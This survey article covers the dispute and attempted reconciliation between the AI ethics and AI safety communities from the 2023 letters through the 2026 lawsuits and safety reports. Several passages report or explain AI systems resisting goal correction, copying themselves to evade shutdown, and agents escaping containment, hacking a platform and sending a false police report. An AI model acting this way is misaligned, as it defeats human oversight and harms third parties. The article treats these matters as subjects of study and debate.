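# Attempts to reconcile AI ethics and AI safety since 2023

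## The two research communities and their dispute over the 2023 letters

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study how artificial intelligence can harm people. Researchers in AI ethics concentrate on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems in use, including present harms such as discrimination, wrongful automated decisions, surveillance and misinformation. Researchers in AI safety try to make increasingly capable systems reliable and controllable, and they worry most about large-scale catastrophes, including an irreversible loss of human control and human extinction. The two groups were on bad terms well before either was widely known. The journalist Kelsey Piper described them as two factions in 2022. That November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, on leave at OpenAI to work on safety, told an audience that they "despise each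 other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) calls this remark overly pointed but truer than one might wish. Two open letters in the spring of 2023 brought the quarrel into the newspapers.

### What each community works on

The communities grew out of different disciplines. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. They trace AI safety to problems that control theorists posed in the mid-twentieth century, and to a later community that formed around preventing human extinction. AI ethics has two main academic conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), where computer scientists publish alongside lawyers and sociologists.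 AI safety is more scattered, with arguments circulating in books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in preprints and on web forums, and much of the technical work happens at the companies that build the most capable models.

A typical problem in AI ethics is deciding what makes an automated decision fair. Suppose a lender uses a model to choose who gets a loan, and 60 of every 100 applicants in one group would repay, compared with 30 in another. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would make no errors in either group, but it would approve the first group at twice the rate of the second. If the lender insists on equal approval rates, say 45 in each group, it must refuse 15 people who would have repaid and lend to 15 who will not. Equal approval rates and equal error rates are both reasonable readings of "fair", and with groups like these a lender can have both only by ignoring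 who is likely to repay. Researchers have to argue for one reading over another and then audit real systems, whose predictions are far from perfect and whose records may reflect past discrimination. Other researchers classify the harms. At AIES, Rismani, Henne and colleagues (2023) presented *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, a taxonomy meant to help developers anticipate how their systems might harm people.

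The standard problem in AI safety is specifying a goal. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) lay out the reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Nobody can write down exactly what they want a machine to do, just as King Midas did not exclude food when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Intermediate aims such as staying switched on and keeping its goal unchanged will help the machine achieve whatever goal it ends up with. A capable enough system therefore has a reason to resist when its makers try to correct a mistake in its goal, and a system much more capable than its makers might succeed. The research task is to build systems that accept correction even when their objective is wrong.

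### The letters and the replies

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The page now shows 31,810 signatures. The letter also addressed present harms. It first asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, then turned to "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. It called for watermarking, auditing and liability for harm. It cited, among other research, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper on the harms of large language models.

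Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised the letter calling for an AI pause, which had cited their paper *Stochastic Parrots*. In a joint statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and pointed out that they had proposed them first, but found these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, summarised their position in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which argues that harm follows from what people and corporations do with automated systems, and that regulators should pursue transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign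 citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The research institute Data & Society joined the criticism on 3 April with *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), which asked for rights-based government regulation instead of more industry self-regulation.

In May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the pause letter, the statement named no present harm, although Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, mentioned misinformation and malicious use in the accompanying press release. Alex Hanna and Bender replied in Scientific American that the real threat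 was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not "the imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

FAccT's executive committee responded more mildly in June. In a statement from the FAccT community, which more than 250 people eventually signed, the committee welcomed the growing calls for AI that protects the public interest and urged policymakers to use the tools that years of research had already produced. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League signed it. So did Atoosa Kasirzadeh, David Krueger and Vincent Conitzer, who also signed the extinction statement, Krueger and Conitzer on the Center for AI Safety's longer list. Three people are few among hundreds of signatories, but these researchers saw no contradiction between the two texts.

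### The distraction argument

Most of the replies rested on one claim, the distraction argument: attention to extreme risks takes attention and resources away from present harms. Critics usually made it in a sentence or two, in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt it from such sources as an explicit argument:

1. Talk of extreme risks has four effects: it raises hype and investment in AI; it lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they advocate self-regulation; it lets companies frame public discussion around the future; and it leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
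2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues find them "largely unsupported". Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives dominate policy debate in many industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. As for legislation, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise by arguing that attention need not be a fixed quantity, but they concede some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data may be worth paying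 for on one view of the risks and useless on another.

This reconstruction is careful, but it relies mostly on a handful of American episodes, and one of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute. A veto in California cannot show how legislators elsewhere would have spent their time if nobody had raised the risk of human extinction.

Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, offers a more useful way to frame the disagreement over whether attention is fixed. If the two fields share a fixed pool of attention, AI ethics loses whatever AI safety gains, but new attention to one field may enlarge the pool. Suppose each extra unit of attention to AI safety raises their combined total by *k* units. Attention to AI ethics then changes by *k* − 1 units, so it falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The distraction argument amounts to the claim that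 *k* is below 1, which would have to be measured.

### What the tests found

The best measurements so far concern ordinary people's worries. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Different groups read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI's extreme risks, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact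 would be.

The table shows the effects of the headlines about extreme risks. The coefficients are average shifts on the rating scale, and the P values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Shift | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause extreme risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
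| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about extreme risks and generally no less worried about present harms, which they rated as more likely throughout. One result favours the critics. In the second study, participants rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower after reading about extinction, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The third study, which had more participants, did not reproduce this drop. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one looks unlikely, though a small one is possible.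 An earlier experiment by Friedrich in 2023, described by Häggström, found that people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of tackling AI ethics problems.

However, participants could rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas editors must choose what goes on the front page and committees can hold only so many hearings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from living through months of coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes stated the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

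Data from outside the laboratory address the real complaint more directly, but they are harder to interpret. In December 2023 Erich Grunewald compiled indirect measures of attention to AI ethics before and after the letters. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he found that Google searches for the field and its concerns had held steady or grown, and that foundations had kept funding its organisations. President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn covered bias, fraud and job displacement. The British government's AI Safety Summit did prioritise extreme risks, which Swoboda and colleagues attribute to the tendency of international meetings to take up global problems. Häggström interprets the figures as a substantial net gain for AI ethics during 2023, but warns that they cannot establish cause. If ChatGPT's release increased interest in everything to do with AI, then AI ethics could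 have grown, but less than it would have without the letters. The figures also cover only a few months after the letters, and grants take longer than that to respond to a change of fashion.

The version of the distraction complaint that AI ethics researchers care about most remains largely untested. Bristow and colleagues record it as an institutional grievance that AI safety has recruited students more effectively, placed sympathetic people in influential positions and steered how governments frame the problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise, agenda-setting and regulatory attention have been diverted. Answering that question would require several years of grant records and legislative calendars, and some estimate of what would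 have happened otherwise.

The dispute over attention and funding may depend partly on how likely extreme risk from AI is. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, has called that risk a "ghost story". If she is right, any money spent on preventing it is wasted, even if AI ethics loses no funding. If Häggström is right that the danger is real, some loss of attention to other problems may be justified. Bristow and colleagues likewise think that the likelihood of uncontrollable AI is arguably one of the root disagreements, and that it leads to the quarrels over urgency, resources and good faith.

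### Objections to the picture of two camps

Bristow and colleagues accept that the communities differ in more than their forecasts. AI safety research tends to express utilitarian values, counting everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while AI ethics gives priority to the people who already carry most of the burden. But they reject the idea that these two positions divide up the field. People disagree about whether intelligence can be quantified, whether open-source models are dangerous, and whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic. Many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. The field also includes accelerationists, who want AI developed faster, as well as security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people in poorer countries with concerns of their own. Häggström also thinks the dispute makes no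 sense without the accelerationists as a third side.

They worry that the stereotype will come true if people keep repeating it. In a short version for AIES in 2024, they recommend, among other things, testing disputed claims empirically and acting as a "surprising validator", someone who says openly when the other side is right. They also believe that those who reject any bridging are a minority. That may be true, but they give no count, and they withheld the references to those critics because the topic is sensitive.

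Bender objects to talk of a split from the opposite direction. In her July 2023 post, *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, she rejects the word itself because a schism is a break within a body that was once united, and in her view these two communities never were. The post is hardly conciliatory. Bristow and colleagues cite it for the charges that AI safety's concerns are rooted in eugenics and that its ideas contain nothing of value, and for the remark that elites are unlikely to suffer from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first".

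Bender seems to be right on the narrow historical point, and the origins that Bristow and colleagues describe support her. The two communities came from different disciplines and in many cases had never had a substantive exchange. Later co-authorship studies also found that most collaborations stay within one community. But separate origins do not determine whether the two can work together now, and Kasirzadeh, Krueger and Conitzer had signed both statements within weeks.

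## Arguments for an alliance, and joint campaigns

The idea that the two communities should cooperate is older than the letters. Piper argued in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Vox, August 2022) that they were often working on similar problems. She observed that climate scientists who study today's warming do not usually condemn colleagues who study its long-term effects. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that some people who work on long-term AI policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" the immediate harms, in a passage reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022).

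Since the letters, advocates of an alliance have argued that present harms and extreme risks have the same causes, that the same policies would reduce both, and that the same companies obstruct efforts to address them. These claims do not depend on one another. For example, two dangers with unrelated causes could still justify the same law on audits.

### Shared causes

In their Time article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) base their argument for an alliance on two root causes. Engineers do not know how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended, and companies compete to release AI systems with little accountability for the consequences. Both writers had volunteered to help draft the extinction statement and collect its signatures.

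Their example of the first cause is an algorithm for allocating health care. Its designers wanted care to go to the patients who needed it most, but they used the cost of a patient's care as a measurable proxy for need. Because of institutional racism, hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients. Suppose a health system spends $1,000 per point of need on white patients and $700 on Black patients, and the algorithm offers extra help to anyone whose expected cost reaches $8,000. A white patient qualifies with 8 points of need, while a Black patient needs about 11.4. Nobody has to intend this result, and predicting costs more accurately would only reproduce the old spending pattern more closely.

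The designers asked for something other than what they meant, as King Midas did, and AI safety's standard problem begins with the same mistake. The difference is in how easily the mistake can be corrected. Once somebody notices the proxy, the hospital can replace cost with a direct measure of illness, and nothing in the algorithm will prevent the change. The argument for extreme risk needs the further premise that a sufficiently capable system would resist such a correction. Solving the technical problem also wouldn't remove every present harm. For example, a face-recognition system that does exactly what a police force intends is more effective for surveillance than a faulty one.

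The second cause, competition, applies to a wider range of harms. Brauner and Chan blame it for Microsoft's rushed release of its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. They also cite the Dutch tax authority, which relied on AI-generated risk profiles when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty by demanding repayment. The tax authority had no competitors, so this case is better evidence of weak accountability than of competition. Brauner and Chan expect the same economic pressure to make companies cut safety testing, replace human workers and give AI systems more autonomy. Such systems could eventually run much of the economy and the armed forces, and by then a mismatch between their goals and ours might be impossible to undo.

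Even someone who accepts all this may decline the alliance. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, and that researchers can reduce even that risk by working on pressing present problems, without making extinction a global priority. If the causes are shared, that conclusion is hard to dismiss. Brauner and Chan's best answer is that there may be little time to build international institutions. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI could broadly surpass human cognitive abilities within five to twenty years. They also concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction, so common causes give the two sides a reason to cooperate on only part of their work.

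### Shared policies

In June 2023, shortly after publishing the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety endorsed three proposals that others had made about present harms: legal liability for developers, regulatory scrutiny of how companies build their models, and human oversight of automated decisions. Its one-page *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* takes the first two from a brief by the AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of technology companies, and the third from the European Union's draft AI Act.

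Fourteen months later, Arnold and Toner (2024), both at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published a longer list in Lawfare, in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*. They also wanted clear liability, and they added independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, and compulsory disclosure of training data and internal test results. To support these measures, they called for regulators who understand AI and a science of measurement that lets anyone compare one system with another. They suggested that, as a first step, the American government could buy certain AI systems only if an outside auditor had certified them.

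The table sets out what each side could expect to gain. The benefits of audits are those that Brauner and Chan describe.

| Policy | Gain against present harms | Gain against extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for developers | Redress for misinformation and algorithmic bias | Companies have a reason to put safety first |
| Scrutiny of training data and design | Less bias, and payment for copyrighted work | Fewer badly specified goals, and slower capabilities research |
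| Human oversight | People can override biased or false outputs | People can detect and disable a hazardous system |
| Independent audits | Auditors find bias, as they did in facial recognition | Auditors may catch systems that evade control or copy themselves |
| Incident tracking and disclosure | Regulators see where to act now | Regulators see how more powerful models might fail |

Oversight of training data, one of these entries, is not really common ground. The Center for AI Safety sees a benefit in slowing "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research", which matters much less to someone who wants fair lending decisions. Liability suits present harms better than extreme risks. A family that a tax office has wrongly accused can sue, but nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the company along with its victims. Liability therefore reduces extreme risks only if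 the fear of paying for smaller accidents makes companies careful in general.

A deeper objection is that the two sides would choose different tests and different rules. An auditor with money for one study has to decide whether to compare a hiring model's error rates across racial groups or check whether a new chatbot can copy itself to another server. The two sides would also disagree about which systems the rules should cover. Brauner and Chan propose that governments monitor large uses of computing power. That would reveal the training of the biggest models, but the Dutch risk profiles presumably needed very little computing power, so the monitoring would have missed them.

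Supporters of an alliance reply that each community can run the tests it cares about, and that a law requiring audits would create demand, methods and trained auditors for both. This answer is reasonable while the total budget is growing, but it is weaker in a legislature, where a bill's sponsor may have to give up half of the bill to pass the rest.

Some people in AI safety worry that a broad coalition would dilute their goals and discourage members from saying things that allies find strange. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes a long-standing worry in the movement that attention to ordinary concerns would come at the expense of extreme risks and perhaps drive them out of legislation altogether. This worry is the reverse of the argument that extreme risks distract from present harms. The article responds that the public's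 worries about job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance are connected to AI safety's own worries about loss of control. Other supporters of an alliance say that groups can cooperate on particular bills while pursuing their own research, and that allies bring knowledge as well as constraints.

Some evidence suggests that limited cooperation of this kind is possible. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy* cites the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order as measures that both communities supported. But supporting a finished law is easier than negotiating a draft, and the article does not describe what either side gave up.

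### A shared opponent

The same article, whose author belongs to the AI safety community, is mainly about lobbying. It cites a Politico report that companies were spending "tens of millions of dollars" to block strict rules on advanced AI. Transformer counted thirty lobbyists pushing Meta's position on AI, and IBM told Politico that it had about ten working on the subject full time. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with industry and trade associations. OpenAI publicly favoured regulation while lobbying to weaken the AI Act.

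Companies could also use the dispute to oppose regulation. Nick Clegg of Meta urged people to concentrate on current problems instead of "speculative future risks", which is close to what critics in AI ethics were saying. Arnold and Toner quote another technology executive who wanted no regulation until "some meaningful harm" had happened. An executive's use of the distraction argument does not make it false, and the researchers who first made it were not trying to protect Meta. But together, the two executives' arguments would rule out nearly all regulation, since extreme risks would be too speculative to regulate and present harms apparently not meaningful enough. A manifesto popular with Silicon Valley investors listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy".

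Some advocates go further and attribute all these harms to the power of a few companies to make decisions for everyone else. On this view, it hardly matters whether AI is a crude imitator of text or close to superintelligence. In the first case, the companies use exaggerated promises to excuse the damage their products do, and in the second, they gamble with everyone's lives. These advocates want to curb the companies in either case, through the courts, competition law and limits on research, and they think the two communities can postpone their scientific dispute.

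That conclusion is hasty. If extreme risks are negligible, the case against the companies depends on how their present harms compare with the benefits of their products, and a person might reasonably want better rules without wanting to halt the research. Many present harms also come from organizations other than the AI companies. In Brauner and Chan's two main examples, a tax office and a health system made the decisions, so breaking the power of OpenAI would not have helped the Dutch families or the Black patients.

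The two communities also differ in how close they are to the companies, which employ many AI safety researchers. Arnold and Toner add that AI ethics shares many concerns with the left, while much of AI safety is closer to libertarians in the technology industry or to national security hawks. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* calls the struggle over AI a fight "about power, not progress", which could be the alliance's slogan, but it also treats "speculative doomsday predictions" as part of the confusion. The Center for AI Safety had endorsed AI Now's proposals on liability and scrutiny, but this did not make AI Now more receptive to talk of extinction.

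### AlgorithmWatch's objection

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, published the most developed argument against an alliance on current terms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to centring the debate on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. They mainly criticise longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by impartial calculation.

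Their argument is about expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If a trillion people could live in the future and a research project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, the project's expected value is a million lives. That is ten times the expected value of a reform that would certainly protect 100,000 people today. If a thousand trillion people could live in the future, the project's expected value is ten thousand times the reform's. Anyone who accepts this method can outweigh any present concern by imagining a larger future, and the calculation leaves out rights that nobody may trade away. The precision is also false, because the probabilities come from experts' personal judgments and not from repeated observations.

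Loi and colleagues conclude that real dialogue is impossible as long as such frameworks dominate, because one side's method is built to override the other's concerns. They also accuse longtermists of neglecting slower routes to disaster, such as human rights violations that weaken democracy and leave societies unable to respond to a common threat. Finally, they argue that safety research benefits the companies by letting them look responsible at no cost to their business, because extinction, unlike a fine, is not a loss they would ever have to report.

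The criticism of expected value is sound against anyone who reasons this way, but it doesn't apply to everyone who worries about extreme risks. Brauner and Chan appeal to a danger that might arrive within twenty years and would kill people who are alive now, not to trillions of future people. A one per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Loi and colleagues doubt the one per cent, but that is a disagreement about evidence and leaves room for discussion. A longtermist and a human rights lawyer can also vote for the same liability law for different reasons, though they will disagree when the coalition has to choose between two bills.

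Sigal Samuel, another Vox journalist, offers a different explanation of why such discussions fail. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, she compares the belief that superintelligence would kill everyone with the belief that AI is a normal technology to which society can adapt. Each combines assumptions, values and ways of interpreting evidence, and she found it hard to entertain both at once, as with the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. She asks whether a different narrative might be needed. Her two camps don't correspond exactly to AI safety and AI ethics, since a researcher who documents wrongful arrests may not see present-day AI as reassuringly normal. In *The case for slowing down AI* (2023), published nine days before the pause letter, Samuel had also argued for slower progress, a demand that people with either set of worries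 could support.

### The superintelligence statement and the 2026 lawsuits

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, released its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support for it. The dangers named in the preamble were economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, threats to national security, and human extinction. Civil liberties and dignity are familiar subjects in AI ethics, but the preamble listed them as things a future technology might destroy, and did not mention discrimination or wrongful decisions by existing systems.

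Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too. Other signatories who attracted attention included Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Prince Harry. This was an alliance across party lines more than one between research communities. To sign, an AI ethics researcher who considers superintelligence a fantasy would have had to call for a ban on it in terms that lend the idea credibility.

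People in AI safety also disagree about the ban. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, describes a growing split between people who want to reach superintelligence first but "safely" and people who oppose the race. A respondent on the Effective Altruism Forum judged that most of effective altruism's money and influence was on the side of racing. AI ethics researchers who want allies against the companies can therefore expect support from only part of AI safety.

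A year later the campaign moved to the courts. On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four non-profits asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer advocacy groups. They do not include the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety or any of the organisations that led the criticism of the 2023 letters.

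The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with events that had already happened. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from OpenAI's protected environments and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI discovered this days later. In other incidents, agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents don't fit the familiar division of labour between AI ethics and AI safety, because they are harms by systems already in use and also cases of the loss of control that AI safety researchers had predicted.

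From there the plaintiffs proceed to the future. They warn of a permanent loss of control and a growing risk to humanity's existence, and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
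- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Bias, surveillance and wrongful decisions about welfare or credit are not on the list, and Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) puts bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline. But the plaintiffs do claim, Swenson reports, that they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat, a complaint that AI ethics researchers would recognise. In 2023 critics blamed such diversion on people who talked about extreme risks, while the plaintiffs blame the companies that create those risks.

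State governments have combined the two kinds of harm more directly. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had given information to school shooters, offered guidance on self-harm and addicted young users. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though the judge had not yet ruled. In October eight more states sued over claims that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. In the same suits, they seek financial penalties for these alleged harms and ask the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned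 with human values.

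## How the Science paper and the International AI Safety Reports treat both kinds of harm

Scientists addressed both kinds of harm in a single document well before the states' lawsuit did. In May 2024, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, who describe it as a "short consensus paper". Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that has appeared in two full editions. Some thirty governments nominated advisers to the review.

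### The claim in *Science*

The *Science* paper begins its account of the risks with harms to society. Advanced AI systems "threaten to amplify social injustice", erode social stability and weaken people's shared understanding of reality. They could help criminals and terrorists. In the hands of a few powerful actors, they could deepen global inequality, automate warfare, and make manipulation and surveillance pervasive. Much of this list could appear in a FAccT paper, and so could many of the references. The paper cites an overview of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks and others, but also two FAccT papers, Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, and a guide to evaluating the social impact of generative AI co-written by Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*.

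The Science paper's word "amplify" presents injustice mainly as an existing trend that future systems could make worse. The paper gives injustice one paragraph, and the next six are about autonomous systems. Such a system might pursue a badly specified goal, acquire money and allies, and copy itself to other servers so that nobody can stop it. Or people might hand over control, because a company or an army that pays humans to check every decision could lose to one that doesn't.

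Bengio and colleagues address the quarrel between the two communities only after this. They write that misinformation and algorithmic discrimination are "already evident today", and that it is vital both to deal with these harms and to anticipate new ones, which is "not a question of either/or". They argue that present and emerging risks often share mechanisms, patterns and solutions, so money spent on governance and safety will "bear fruit on multiple fronts".

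The *Science* paper supports this claim by citing the Time article by Brauner and Chan and the Center for AI Safety's one-page list of policies. Brauner also co-wrote the *Science* paper. Both sources argue for cooperation, but neither measures how often the two kinds of risk share a cause or a remedy. The claim may still be right, but the sources support it less than a reader of *Science* might assume.

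### From the claim to the proposals

The Science paper's research agenda has nine areas. One of them, "Inclusive AI development", concerns bias. In a single sentence, the paper calls for ways to reduce bias and to take account of the values of the different groups that AI will affect. The other areas are oversight and honesty, robustness, interpretability and transparency, failures so far seen only in theory or the laboratory, tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of alignment, risk assessment, and resilience against misuse. Some of these would also help with present harms. For example, an applicant contesting a refused loan would be better off if somebody understood how the lender's model worked.

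"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" then asks large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on these challenges and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". It doesn't specify how to divide the money. To meet the request, a company with a research budget of $2.7 billion would have to spend $900 million. If it spread the money evenly over the nine areas, bias would get $100 million, or just under 4 per cent of the budget. It could also meet the request by spending the whole sum on checking whether its models can help build weapons. "Ethical use" is also narrower than it sounds, because the paper introduces the research agenda as a way to ensure the safe and ethical use of "generalist, autonomous AI systems", a description that doesn't fit a tax office's risk scores.

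The governance proposals concentrate on the same systems. Regulators would direct their "most pressing scrutiny" at the few most powerful models, which developers train on billion-dollar supercomputers, and avoid burdening "small, predictable AI models". Outside auditors would get deep access to frontier systems to look for abilities such as hacking, self-replication and help with pandemic pathogens. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system will not cross certain red lines. Governments would prepare to license exceptionally capable systems and, if necessary, halt their development.

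Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and legal liability could serve both communities, although the Science paper's liability rule is for "frontier AI developers and owners". The paper's proposals would largely not cover the health care algorithm and the Dutch fraud profiles that Brauner and Chan describe. Its authors would hardly call fraud profiling a low-risk use of AI, but they propose nothing aimed at preventing false accusations. That is reasonable for a paper about extreme risks, but it means that the promise of benefits on several fronts depends mostly on methods and institutions spreading from frontier models to ordinary ones.

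### The draft and the authors

The first public version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, had a broader title than the published version, without the word "extreme", but a narrower research agenda. None of the agenda's five areas concerned bias. The published version added "Inclusive AI development" and a call to assess risk in its social context, and expanded "interpretability" to "interpretability and transparency". It also supported its list of harms to society with six references instead of two.

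Other changes went the opposite way. The draft called for "research breakthroughs in AI safety and ethics", a phrase missing from the revision. The "either/or" passage and the demand for one-third of budgets appear in both versions. On balance, the revision gave AI ethics a little more space but identified the paper more openly with AI safety.

Deciding which of the 25 authors count as AI ethics researchers requires some judgement. Most are computer scientists who work on machine learning. The exceptions include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and scholars of law and public policy. The paper's reference list shows that three authors had published at the main AI ethics conferences, all on subjects close to AI safety. David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj contributed to a FAccT paper on the harms of increasingly autonomous algorithms, and Gillian Hadfield wrote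 for AIES about what people who specify goals for AI can learn from incomplete contracts. None of the authors gives an affiliation with DAIR, the AI Now Institute or Data & Society, so the consensus does not include the organisations that had objected most loudly to the 2023 letters.

### Bias and loss of control in the 2025 edition

The International AI Safety Report has a broader basis because countries at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), already had sections on bias, privacy and the environment. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, in time for a summit in Paris.

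Thirty governments, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated one member of the advisory panel. Some chose professors and others chose officials, including one from the US Department of Commerce. A separate group of independent experts wrote the text under Bengio's direction. They had full discretion over it but made no policy recommendations. The group included Deborah Raji, known for auditing commercial face recognition for bias, and Emma Strubell, known for measuring the energy that language models consume. In all, 96 experts contributed.

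They sorted the risks by cause:

- **Malicious use** covers fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions** are unreliability, bias and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks** come from widespread use: effects on jobs, the gap in research between countries, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement.

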